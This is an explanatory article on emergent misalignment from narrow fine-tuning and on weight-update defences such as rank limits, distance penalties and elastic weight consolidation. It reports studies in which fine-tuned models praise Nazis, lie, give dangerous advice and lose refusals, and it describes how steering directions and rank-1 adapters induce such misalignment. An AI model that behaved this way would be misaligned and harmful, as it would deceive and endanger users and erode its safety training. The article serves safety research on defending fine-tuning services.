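# Constraining weight updates to prevent misalignment from fine-tuning: distance penalties, frozen layers and safety-subspace projection

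## Fine-tuning, emergent misalignment and where a constraint can act

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Companies use it to turn a general chat model into, say, a legal assistant or a coding assistant that follows house rules. The chat model has usually already had safety training, which makes it decline dangerous requests and avoid harmful advice, and fine-tuning can undo some of that training. One family of defences tries to limit the damage by restricting how the model's internal numbers, called weights, may change during fine-tuning.

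Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can lead to broadly harmful behaviour on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a dataset of insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 user requests for Python code paired with replies containing security holes. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the replies carried no warning. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

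How often emergent misalignment appears depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures of 20% misaligned answers on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected and 6% on 48 questions that they had registered in advance. The 6% figure better indicates how a model behaves on questions that weren't chosen to show the effect. The eight selected questions are more sensitive to misalignment, and most later work uses them.

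Two control datasets narrow down the cause. In one, the same requests received secure code, and the model stayed aligned. In the other, the replies were the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as a security course, and broad misalignment largely disappeared. So the insecure code cannot be the whole cause, and a provider that screens only the replies in a customer's dataset could not tell the harmful version from the educational one.

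Contrary to first appearances, training on the educational control can also produce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues retrained on the same data and found that GPT-4.1 behaves well on the plain questions but gives misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt resembles the educational requests. Under the same treatment, GPT-4o gives them only 0.3% of the time. In Nadaf's runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the educational version led to more misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0%) than insecure code did (1.8 to 5.2%), the reverse of the expected order.

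Studies have reproduced the basic effect in large models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose on all six benchmarks, most on deception (23.1 percentage points). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters each. Insecure code has a much weaker effect on smaller open models, so researchers testing defences on them often also train on bad medical, legal or financial advice.

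### Scoring an answer

A second language model, the judge, rates each of the thousands of answers from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least about 50. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish, which is a different kind of failure from misalignment.

Because the rule never counts an incoherent answer as misaligned, a defence that makes more of the model's answers incoherent will appear to reduce misalignment. Evaluations should therefore report the incoherence rate alongside the misalignment rate.

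Measured misalignment rates also depend heavily on how answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical answers with different judges and different treatments of the boundary values, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Nadaf observed that his judge used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so a cut-off at 30 mostly counts how often it gave one particular score. This suggests why the treatment of boundary values can matter so much. Several groups now average over the probabilities that the judge assigns to all possible scores, which reduces this problem, but the results still depend on the judge. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on odd but harmless data and still got misaligned answers, at rates of 5.88% after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological material. A difference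 of two or three percentage points between defences is therefore weak evidence if it has been measured only once.

A single misalignment rate also doesn't show which kinds of harm a model does. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) scored 104 fine-tuned models on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. The rate on the eight standard questions tracked the overall size of the change well (a rank correlation of 0.84) but left about 40% of the variation in the behavioural profiles unexplained. Averaged over the paper's eight open-weight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a score of 0.00 on the standard questions but increased discrimination.

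Careful studies also report in-domain misalignment, the narrow bad behaviour that the training data teaches. They measure it on held-out questions from the same domain, because the model might repeat memorised answers to questions from the training set. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and found 51.6% misaligned answers on held-out coding questions, against 4.0% on general ones. After training on bad security advice, the rate was higher outside the domain, at 26.3% against 16.8% within it. These are single runs, but they show that measuring one rate is no substitute for measuring the other.

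A defence that brings the general misalignment rate down to zero may have blocked the spread of bad behaviour, or it may have stopped the model from learning anything at all. Telling these apart requires the in-domain rate or a score on some harmless task. The general test also needs to exclude in-domain questions. Domingues and colleagues drop requests for malware when they test a model trained on insecure code, because a bad answer to such a request is not a sign of generalisation.

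### Emergent misalignment and loss of refusal

Before emergent misalignment was reported, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning made chat models more willing to carry out harmful instructions, and that even ordinary, well-meant datasets could have this effect to a lesser degree. This loss of refusal differs from emergent misalignment, in which the model introduces the harm in response to an innocent request.

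The two also have different tests. Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. A model could get high harmfulness ratings on that test and still give a harmless reply to "I feel bored", such as a list of hobbies.

Wang and colleagues come close to showing directly that emergent misalignment is distinct from a loss of refusals. They took a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. It scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow weaknesses, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but showed no general malice. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice, it became broadly misaligned, about as much as the safety-trained GPT-4o did, even though it had few refusals to lose.

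In the benchmark of Domingues and colleagues, by contrast, the two Gemma-3 models became clearly more misaligned after fine-tuning, on average over thirteen datasets, while their refusal rates rose slightly, by 2.5 and 3.8 percentage points. In the worst-affected model, Ministral-3-14B, refusals fell by 6.3 points. Each combination of model and dataset rests on one training run, so the small refusal changes are weak evidence individually, but misalignment and refusal rates do not appear to reflect a single underlying quantity.

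There are reasons to expect some overlap between loss of refusal and emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models with stronger initial alignment lost more of it during insecure-code training (a correlation of −0.60). This fits the idea that both harms are erosion of the same safety training, though it may only show that some models are more sensitive to any fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as distinct failures and uses different data to search for the weights behind each. A defence against one harm might well help with the other, but until that is tested, success against one is not evidence about the other. This matters in practice because most methods that constrain weights were built to preserve refusal.

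### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a stack of layers, and most of its numbers are in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of values learned in training. A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers called a vector, by a weight matrix. The vectors that the model computes between the prompt and the answer are called activations. For example, if a weight matrix W₀ has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), the input x = (1, 1) produces the activation W₀x = (2, 1). Real matrices work the same way but have thousands of rows and columns.

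Fine-tuning repeats a short cycle. The model reads a prompt from the dataset and assigns a probability to each piece of the desired answer. A loss function turns low probability into a high penalty. The training program then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. Qi and colleagues write the whole procedure as a search for the change Δθ in the model's weights θ that minimises

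Σ −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ),

summed over the training examples. Nothing in this expression refers to any question outside the dataset. If two changes fit the insecure code equally well and one of them also makes the model recommend crimes, the loss does not distinguish them. A constraint is a way of adding the missing preference.

The update, ΔW, is the difference between the fine-tuned and the initial version of one weight matrix. Full fine-tuning lets every entry of it vary. The popular cheaper method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory. LoRA freezes W₀ and learns the update as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, with r far smaller than d or k. The layer then computes

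h = W₀x + BAx.

B starts at zero, so training begins at the initial model. r caps the update's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which it can move the layer's output. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update has about 16.8 million trainable parameters, and a rank-32 LoRA update has 262,144, or 1.6% as many.

In the toy case, let B be the column (0.3, 0.4) and A the row (1, 0). Then ΔW has rows (0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0) and rank one. The usual measure of its size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

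A norm measures the size of an update but not the directions in which it acts. For the input x = (1, 1), this ΔW shifts the activation by (0.3, 0.4), from (2, 1) to (2.3, 1.4), but for x = (0, 1) it changes nothing. Singular value decomposition finds these directions by splitting any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called its singular value. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. The toy update has one piece, with input direction (1, 0), output direction (0.6, 0.8) and singular value 0.5. In a real update with many pieces, the strongest few may account for most of the change. Researchers also apply this decomposition to activations. Nadaf stacks the differences between activations recorded under a reckless and a cautious description of the speaker, and keeps the top four singular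 directions out of a space of 5,120 dimensions.

Projection takes the part of a vector that lies along chosen directions. For one direction d of length one, the projection of a vector a is (a·d)d, and for several perpendicular directions the projections are added together. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared size of such projections to measure how strongly a prompt's activation lies along a given direction. A matrix can be projected column by column. Projecting the toy update onto the output direction (1, 0) keeps the 0.3 and removes the 0.4, while subtracting that projection from the update leaves only the 0.4. Some defences keep only the part of an update that lies in directions considered safe, and others remove the part that lies in directions considered dangerous, so both depend on how well the directions are chosen.

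### Four places for a constraint

Training runs from data through weights and activations to outputs, and a defence can take hold at any of these points.

| Place | What the defence limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which examples shape the update | Interleaving, which mixes safe examples into the fine-tuning data |
| Outputs | How far the answer probabilities move | A KL penalty, which charges for departing from the initial model's probabilities |
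| Activations | How far the internal vectors move on given inputs | LDIFS, a penalty on squared distance from the initial model's activations |
| Weights | The size, rank, location or direction of ΔW | Low-rank adapters, an L2 penalty toward the initial weights, frozen layers, SafeLoRA's projection |

A penalty on outputs or activations acts only on the inputs for which someone computes it. Kaczér and colleagues compute their KL penalty on the fine-tuning data, so when that data is insecure code, the penalty restrains the model directly on programming prompts and only indirectly on a question about boredom. In the toy example, an activation penalty computed only on the input (0, 1) would stay at zero however large the first column of ΔW became. A limit on the weights holds for every input, but the distance a model moves in weight space does not determine how its behaviour changes. A small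 update may make the model malicious, while a large one may just teach it Faroese.

Defences also differ in when they act. A penalty adds a term to the loss, λ times some distance, but training can still increase that distance if doing so lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty. Freezing a layer or capping the rank rules out certain updates before training begins. Projection after training edits an update that was learned without constraint.

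A fine-tuning service is the natural place to apply any of these constraints. As Qi and colleagues describe it, the customer uploads a dataset, the company trains its model on that data in its own environment, and the customer can then use the result without seeing the weights. When they tested OpenAI's service in 2023, the only training setting they could change was the number of passes over the data. The company thus controls the training procedure and could add a constraint to every job. It does not control the data, and Kaczér and colleagues point out that the danger may not be detectable from the data alone.

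Such a company needs four things from a constraint. First, it must prevent the broad harm. Second, it must let the model learn the customer's task, even one far from anything the initial model does. Kaczér and colleagues test this with question answering in Faroese and with an invented algebra in which the arithmetic signs swap meanings. They also want the model to keep learning narrow misaligned behaviour, which a customer might need, for example, to produce deliberately vulnerable code for testing a security scanner. Third, the answers must stay coherent. Fourth, the constraint must need little computing time and little setup for each job, or providers will leave it out.

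The first two requirements are in tension. A penalty does nothing when λ is zero, and when λ is large enough the customer gets back the initial model. An intermediate λ may block the harm and still let the model learn the task, depending on whether the two need different changes and whether the constrained quantity reflects that difference.

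## Why a low-rank adapter is not enough of a constraint

Fine-tuning with LoRA already constrains the weight update, usually just to save memory. If that constraint also preserved the model's safety training, providers would have a defence without any extra work. The hope is that because an adapter can change few things, it will leave safety intact.

A rank-1 adapter severely restricts the number of trainable parameters. Qwen2.5-14B, the model in several of the experiments below, passes vectors of 5,120 numbers from layer to layer. A 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrix has about 26.2 million entries, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. A rank-1 adapter for the same matrix consists of one column and one row of 5,120 numbers each, so it has 10,240 trainable numbers, about 0.04% as many.

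### What adapters preserve

The best support for the hope that a low-rank adapter is enough of a constraint comes from research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns new ones. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They measured forgetting by the average score on three benchmarks of common sense and school science, where higher scores mean less forgetting. After training on programming questions and answers, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 and the rank-64 LoRA model 0.509. LoRA also preserved old abilities better than weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of restraining training. After training on mathematics, however, the rank-256 LoRA model scored 0.567, only slightly above the fully fine-tuned model's 0.559.

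The LoRA models also learned less. On a set of 164 Python problems, the rank-16 model solved 35.8% and the rank-64 model 41.7% after four passes over the data. Full fine-tuning reached 49.7%, and LoRA needed rank 256 to match it. As Biderman and colleagues point out, a model that changes less will forget less, so the LoRA models may have forgotten less partly because they learned less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares models that fit the new task equally well. LoRA still forgot less, although it could forget more at large learning rates. Even so, in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), the model fine-tuned with plain LoRA lost a substantial part of its earlier performance.

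The measurements of Biderman and colleagues provide little evidence about safety. They started from Llama-2-7B before any instruction tuning, so the model had no safety training to forget. Their benchmarks measure knowledge and common sense, such as how to complete a sentence about baking. An emergently misaligned model can keep these abilities while recommending crimes in fluent, coherent sentences. Inferring that LoRA preserves alignment because it preserves knowledge was reasoning by analogy.

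### Misalignment from a rank-1 adapter

The first experiments on emergent misalignment were already evidence against the analogy, because Betley and colleagues trained all their open models with LoRA. They note this in *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, which lists the effects of changing the rank and of training all the weights as questions for follow-up work.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied the small end of that range in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. A model organism here is a model that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study it. According to Kaczér and colleagues, this work and a companion paper consistently produced emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, using adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible, in only a few layers. The training data included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless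 advice on extreme sports. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that full fine-tuning on such advice, which uses no adapter, also produced the effect in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced the rank-1 result in *An Emergent Mirage*, training a single rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. They sampled 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions at regular points during training, and the misalignment rate rose sharply soon after training began. A rank-32 adapter on all the target matrices had the same effect.

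Rao and colleagues reproduced misalignment from one rank-1 adapter, and the result is more credible because they are otherwise sceptical of the literature. Turner and colleagues had reported an abrupt change in the adapter's direction during training, but Rao and colleagues could not link any such change to the onset of misalignment. They also found that good financial advice seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once mainly because the good answers in their data were longer than the bad ones.

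Restricting the adapter to a single layer does not prevent misalignment either. The forum post *emergent misalignment on a budget* describes training a LoRA adapter on one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with the original insecure code. The scatter of alignment and coherence scores closely matched the one Betley and colleagues published for the same model.

Evidence on refusals is more mixed. Rao and colleagues also ran StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and saw no strong change. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code. The model had answered harmful requests at a rate near zero before training, and became more willing to answer them afterward. The two experiments used different models and data, so their results don't contradict each other, but an adapter evidently doesn't guarantee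 that a model will keep refusing harmful requests.

### Rank sweeps

A small adapter might even make misalignment worse. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (FAR.AI, 2025) proposes that the model already contains a latent misaligned character that would write insecure code. A tightly constrained update has little room to build a new skill, so training instead strengthens this character, which then affects answers on every subject. If this is right, misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks, because an adapter of very low rank should learn almost nothing and one of very high rank should learn the coding habit without strengthening the character.

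FAR.AI trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 adapter ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds for each. Models with higher-rank adapters fitted held-out insecure code steadily better. As predicted, average misalignment was low at the lowest ranks, peaked near rank 50 and fell at higher ranks.

This is weak evidence, as the post makes clear. The misalignment rate was only around 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. Some misalignment remained at the highest ranks, though there should be none if constraint is the only cause. Above rank 192, the researchers compressed the model's weights to four bits to fit it into memory, so those runs differ in more than rank. The memory limit also ruled out full fine-tuning, which would have been the natural end of the series. Models that fitted the data better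 tended to answer ordinary questions with code, which the judge usually rates as incoherent, so the decline in misalignment at high ranks could partly be an artefact of scoring.

Drake and Eberstadt's experiments fill some of these gaps. They used the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, which answers more readily in prose than the coding version, and they included full fine-tuning. With insecure code as the training data, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. In their main comparison, full fine-tuning gave 0.3%, and the rate stayed near zero across four training seeds. The higher-rank models answered more often in code, but the rate also fell among prose answers alone, from 15.8% to 3.1%.

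So the decline in misalignment at high ranks has some independent support, at least on large Qwen models, but the rise at low ranks has none. Rank 1 produced the most misalignment, whereas FAR.AI's hypothesis predicts little there. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the series on the 14- and 7-billion-parameter versions, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, so whatever makes low rank harmful in the 32-billion-parameter model isn't a general property of adapters.

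The training data matters at least as much as the rank. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned, so removing the rank limit did not help with this data. They suggest that insecure code is far from broad misalignment in the model's internal representations, so a model with enough capacity can learn it as a separate skill, and only a model with too little capacity adopts the misaligned character instead. Bad medical advice, on this account, is much closer to broad misalignment, so training on it produces broad misalignment whatever the capacity.

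This account fits their own results, which come from a single model family, but it fits GPT-4o less well. Drake and Eberstadt describe all of Wang and colleagues' experiments as full fine-tuning. In those experiments, incorrect code did cause broad misalignment, although it had to make up about 75% of the data, compared with about 25% for incorrect health advice.

Gulati and Raval (2026) found the opposite trend in a sweep over ranks, reported in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They trained Gemma3-4B, which accepts images and text, on photographs of faces paired with racist replies. They then asked it about unrelated everyday pictures and had a judge score its misalignment from 0 to 100, keeping the worst of three answers to each question. The average score rose from 39 at rank 8 to 71 at rank 256. The rank-8 model scored only 1.2 on text-only questions,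 so testing it on text alone would have made the low rank look like a successful defence.

| Study | Model | Training data | Ranks | Misalignment as rank rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Insecure code | 2–512 | Peaks near 50, at a rate of about 2% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B | Insecure code | 1–64 | Falls from 10.4% to 1.3% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-14B and 7B | Insecure code | 1–64 | Flat, at or below about 2% |
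| Gulati and Raval | Gemma3-4B | Racist replies to photographs | 8–256 | Score rises from 39 to 71 out of 100 |

Part of the disagreement may come from settings other than rank. LoRA software usually multiplies the product BA by a factor α/r, where the user chooses α. Gulati and Raval set α equal to the rank, which keeps the factor at 1. Drake and Eberstadt used a variant that divides α by the square root of r instead. Gulati and Raval's learning rate was also twenty times higher than the one Drake and Eberstadt used for LoRA in their main comparison. None of the sweeps isolates rank well enough to establish a general rule. In practice, a provider would have difficulty choosing a rank, because a high rank looks best for insecure code on one model and worst for racist replies on another, and the provider doesn't know in advance what a customer will upload.

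### What a rank limit leaves open

A limit on rank caps the number of independent directions in an update, but it does not determine which directions these are or how far the update moves along them. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so the layer computes

h = W₀x + (a·x)b.

A rank-1 adapter shifts the layer's output along the same direction b for every input x, by an amount a·x. If adding enough of some direction m to the activations makes the model broadly misaligned, training can set b to m. If training also aligns a with a component that nearly all activations share, a·x will be roughly the same for every prompt, and the adapter will push the model toward misalignment as strongly on a question about boredom as on one about Python. Activations in language models tend to share such a component, and Drake and Eberstadt had to correct for it when comparing directions.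 Any rank limit that permits training at all permits a rank-1 update, so no rank limit excludes this solution.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) reported such a direction in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. Drake and Eberstadt summarise the paper's directions as convergent, steerable and ablatable, meaning that separately fine-tuned models arrive at similar directions, and researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding the direction to its activations or removing it.

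Later experiments support this, with some qualifications. Nadaf took the handful of directions he had extracted from an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and added them to that model's activations. The share of misaligned answers rose with the strength of the addition, up to 45.4%, which was more than in the fine-tuned model he used for comparison. A random vector of the same size had no such effect. No weight had changed, so the capacity for broad misalignment was already in the model, and adding the directions was enough to bring it out.

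Drake and Eberstadt took a single direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions. They also removed a single direction from a model they had trained on bad medical advice, which cut its misalignment rate by about half, from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction made no difference.

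Cao and colleagues ran a similar test for loss of refusal. They averaged the difference in activations between a LoRA-trained model and its initial version, then added that average to the initial model's activations. This made the initial model answer more harmful requests. On both benchmarks, it answered them more often overall than the LoRA-trained model did.

The harmful direction also varies with the training data. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions from four datasets on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Insecure code and bad medical advice scored 0.27, and the other pairs scored between 0.03 and 0.12, whereas repeated runs on insecure code scored between 0.75 and 0.84. The places where the misalignment arises may overlap more. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traces it to attention heads, the parts of a layer that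 carry information from one part of the text to another, and three of the five most important head locations recurred in every fine-tuned model. A defence that blocks one known direction could still miss the one produced by a new dataset.

Reducing the rank of an update after training can make a model less misaligned, but this does not show that limiting the rank during training would prevent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt took the full update from training on bad medical advice and kept only its strongest directions. The fewer they kept, the less misaligned the model was, so in a fully fine-tuned model the harm can be spread over many directions. When the rank is limited from the start, however, training searches for the best solution within that limit, and the rank-1 experiments show that the possible solutions include broad misalignment.

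The customer's task may need a higher rank than the harm does. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on code and mathematics produced updates with ranks 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings. Lowering the rank can therefore remove useful learning well before it removes the harm. In an extreme case, Drake and Eberstadt's rank-1 model produced insecure code, the behaviour in its training data, only 1.4% of the time, yet 10.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

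An adapter with few trainable parameters can still change the weights by a large amount. The toy update from the previous section has rank one and a Frobenius norm of 0.5. Multiplying B by 100 raises the norm to 50 and leaves the rank at one. In practice, scaling factors can also be large. Rao and colleagues followed earlier work in setting α to 256 for their rank-1 adapter, which multiplies BA by 256. For their rank-32 adapter they set α to 64, which gives a factor of 2 under the usual rule of dividing α by the rank.

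Drake and Eberstadt measured how far training on insecure code moved the model's average activations. The distance was 88 with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, and about 154 with full fine-tuning, so the adapter still moved the model more than half as far. Limiting the distance requires a separate constraint, and even that may not favour narrow misalignment over broad misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues cite later work by Soligo's group in which broad misalignment needed a smaller update than narrow misalignment.

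## Penalising distance from the initial weights

A limit on rank leaves the size of an update free, so a natural next step is to penalise the size itself. Let θ stand for all of a model's weights and θ₀ for their initial values. Training with a distance penalty minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where L is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and ‖θ − θ₀‖² is the sum of the squared changes over all the weights. For a single weight matrix, that sum is the squared Frobenius norm of ΔW. The toy update from earlier, with a norm of 0.5, would add 0.125 to the loss at λ = 1. The penalty acts like a spring: at each training step it pulls every weight back toward its initial value, and the pull grows with the distance.

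Xuhong Li and colleagues proposed this penalty in 2018 for adapting image classifiers to new tasks. They named it L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". They reasoned that the weights from earlier training already hold useful knowledge, so a model should stay near them while it learns something new. But the penalty preserves whatever the starting weights contain, useful or not. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) applies an identical penalty to image classifiers, under the name L2 Init, to keep a network able to learn, partly by resetting units that contribute little.

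### Weight decay and elastic weight consolidation

Weight decay adds a similar penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the loss, but it pulls the weights toward zero instead of toward their initial values. The difference matters most for weights that the new data doesn't use. L2-SP leaves such a weight at its initial value, while weight decay shrinks it a little at every step, and any old ability that relied on it fades.

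*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives a small example. A network learned to reproduce a whole image, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on parts of that image. Adding weight decay during fine-tuning made the network forget more of the rest of the image. The paper suggests this was probably because the easiest way to shrink the weights was to degrade the part of the image outside the current training data.

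Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps the initial weights as the target but gives each weight its own penalty:

L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)².

The importance Fᵢ, known as the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's output probabilities on the old task respond to a small change in weight i. The penalty keeps weights that matter to the old task close to their initial values and lets the others move almost freely. To protect alignment this way, a provider would have to measure F on examples of safe behaviour.

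### Decay on LoRA's factors

With LoRA, weight decay usually applies to the factors A and B. Shrinking these factors pulls the model toward its initial weights, where BA = 0, but this differs from penalising the size of the update, ‖BA‖.

In the toy example, B is the column (0.3, 0.4) and A the row (1, 0), so ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Dividing A by √2 and multiplying B by √2 lowers this sum to 1 without changing the product BA or the model's behaviour. Decay therefore acts partly by rebalancing the factors. Once training with such a penalty has settled at a minimum, no small change to the factors can lower their summed squared norms without changing the product. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) uses this property in its analysis of networks made of several linear layers.

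For an update BA with factors B and A, the lowest possible value of ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² is twice the sum of the update's singular values, whereas ‖BA‖² is the sum of their squares. An update with ten singular values of 0.1 and an update with a single singular value of 0.316 both have a squared Frobenius norm of 0.1, so an L2 penalty on the update is the same for both. Decay on the factors penalises the spread-out update about three times as heavily (2.0 against 0.63). It therefore favours updates concentrated in a few directions, which offers little protection because a rank-1 adapter is enough to cause broad misalignment.

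Weight decay on the LoRA matrices also leaves out the scaling factor that LoRA software applies to their product. This scaling factor was 256 in one of the rank-1 experiments described earlier.

A true distance penalty for LoRA takes little compute. ‖BA‖² equals the trace of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ), where BᵀB and AAᵀ are both r × r matrices, so the full update never has to be built. In full fine-tuning, the penalty requires a second copy of the initial weights, which takes about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. Compute and memory are therefore not the main obstacles to a provider using the penalty.

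### Which changes survive the penalty

A simplified case shows what the penalty keeps. Suppose that ordinary training would move the model a distance m along some direction in weight space, and that the loss along this direction is (h/2)(d − m)², where d is the distance moved so far. The curvature h measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. Adding the penalty (λ/2)d² and setting the derivative to zero gives

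h(d − m) + λd = 0, so d = m · h/(h + λ).

Along a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, a model trained with penalty strength λ moves h/(h + λ) times as far as it would without the penalty. With λ = 1, it moves 91% as far where the curvature is 10 and 9% as far where the curvature is 0.1.

Moving the full distance m lowers the loss by hm²/2, so h also measures how much the loss falls per unit of squared distance. The penalty therefore preserves the changes that most improve the fit to the customer's data for the least movement. The formula does not distinguish safe changes from harmful ones. If becoming reckless about everything has a curvature of 10 and becoming reckless only about medicine has a curvature of 0.1, the penalty removes most of the narrow change and leaves the broad one nearly intact. If the curvatures were reversed, the penalty would be a good defence.

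Elastic weight consolidation changes the fraction of the move that remains to h/(h + λF), where h is the curvature and F is the importance. With λ = 1 and a curvature of 10, 99.9% of the move remains if F is 0.01, but only 9% if F is 100. In principle, a large F could limit movement in a harmful direction even when the fine-tuning data strongly favours it. But the usual version assigns an importance to each weight separately, so it would not stop a harmful change spread over many individually unimportant weights.

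Real losses are not quadratic, and the directions in a network interact. Still, the calculation reduces the question to whether the broad or the narrow solution fits the data with less movement from the initial weights, which researchers can measure.

### Broad misalignment may be the closer solution

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, measured this for bad medical advice. They first needed a model that gave bad advice about medicine but behaved well otherwise, which was surprisingly hard to produce. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. When they mixed in good advice from other domains, the model still became broadly misaligned with only one sixth of the data bad. Diluting the bad advice 1:12 reduced general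 misalignment to zero, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The researchers succeeded by penalising changes in behaviour outside medicine. GPT-4o rewrote each medical example as a parallel one in another domain such as finance, and they applied a KL penalty on these examples. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

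The researchers trained matching narrow and broad solutions as a rank-1 adapter, a rank-32 adapter and a steering vector (a single trained vector added to the activations). All three acted on one layer in the middle of a 48-layer model. To compare efficiency, the researchers scaled the trained parameters by a range of factors and recorded the training loss at each resulting norm. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than the broad solutions' lowest loss.

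The broad solutions were also more stable. When the researchers mixed random noise into the trained parameters, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution in every set-up. When they removed the KL penalty and continued training from a narrow solution, the model became broadly misaligned again. Soligo and colleagues developed this work into a 2026 paper. According to Kaczér and colleagues, that paper found that even minimal training without the penalty was enough to bring back broad misalignment.

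Oddly, a generally malicious model fits bad medical advice better than a model that is bad only about medicine. In the comments under the post, one author suggested that the narrow model has to detect internally whether a question is medical. When it misses a medical question, it would give a very low probability to the bad answer in the training data, and the loss would penalise that heavily. A reader objected that language models recognise medical questions easily and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The author offered this explanation only as a possibility, so the reason for the difference remains open.

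If the measurement is right, an L2 penalty could make matters worse. Let b be the broad update and n the narrow one. If b has both the lower training loss and the smaller norm, then

L(b) + (λ/2)‖b‖² < L(n) + (λ/2)‖n‖²

for every λ, so no setting of the penalty would make training prefer the narrow solution. This is an inference from the measured norms and losses, which come from one kind of training data and updates to a single layer. No published experiment appears to have tested an L2 penalty toward the initial weights on emergent misalignment directly. Kaczér and colleagues, who describe their work as the first systematic study of defences during training, compared five methods, and none of them penalises distance in weight space.

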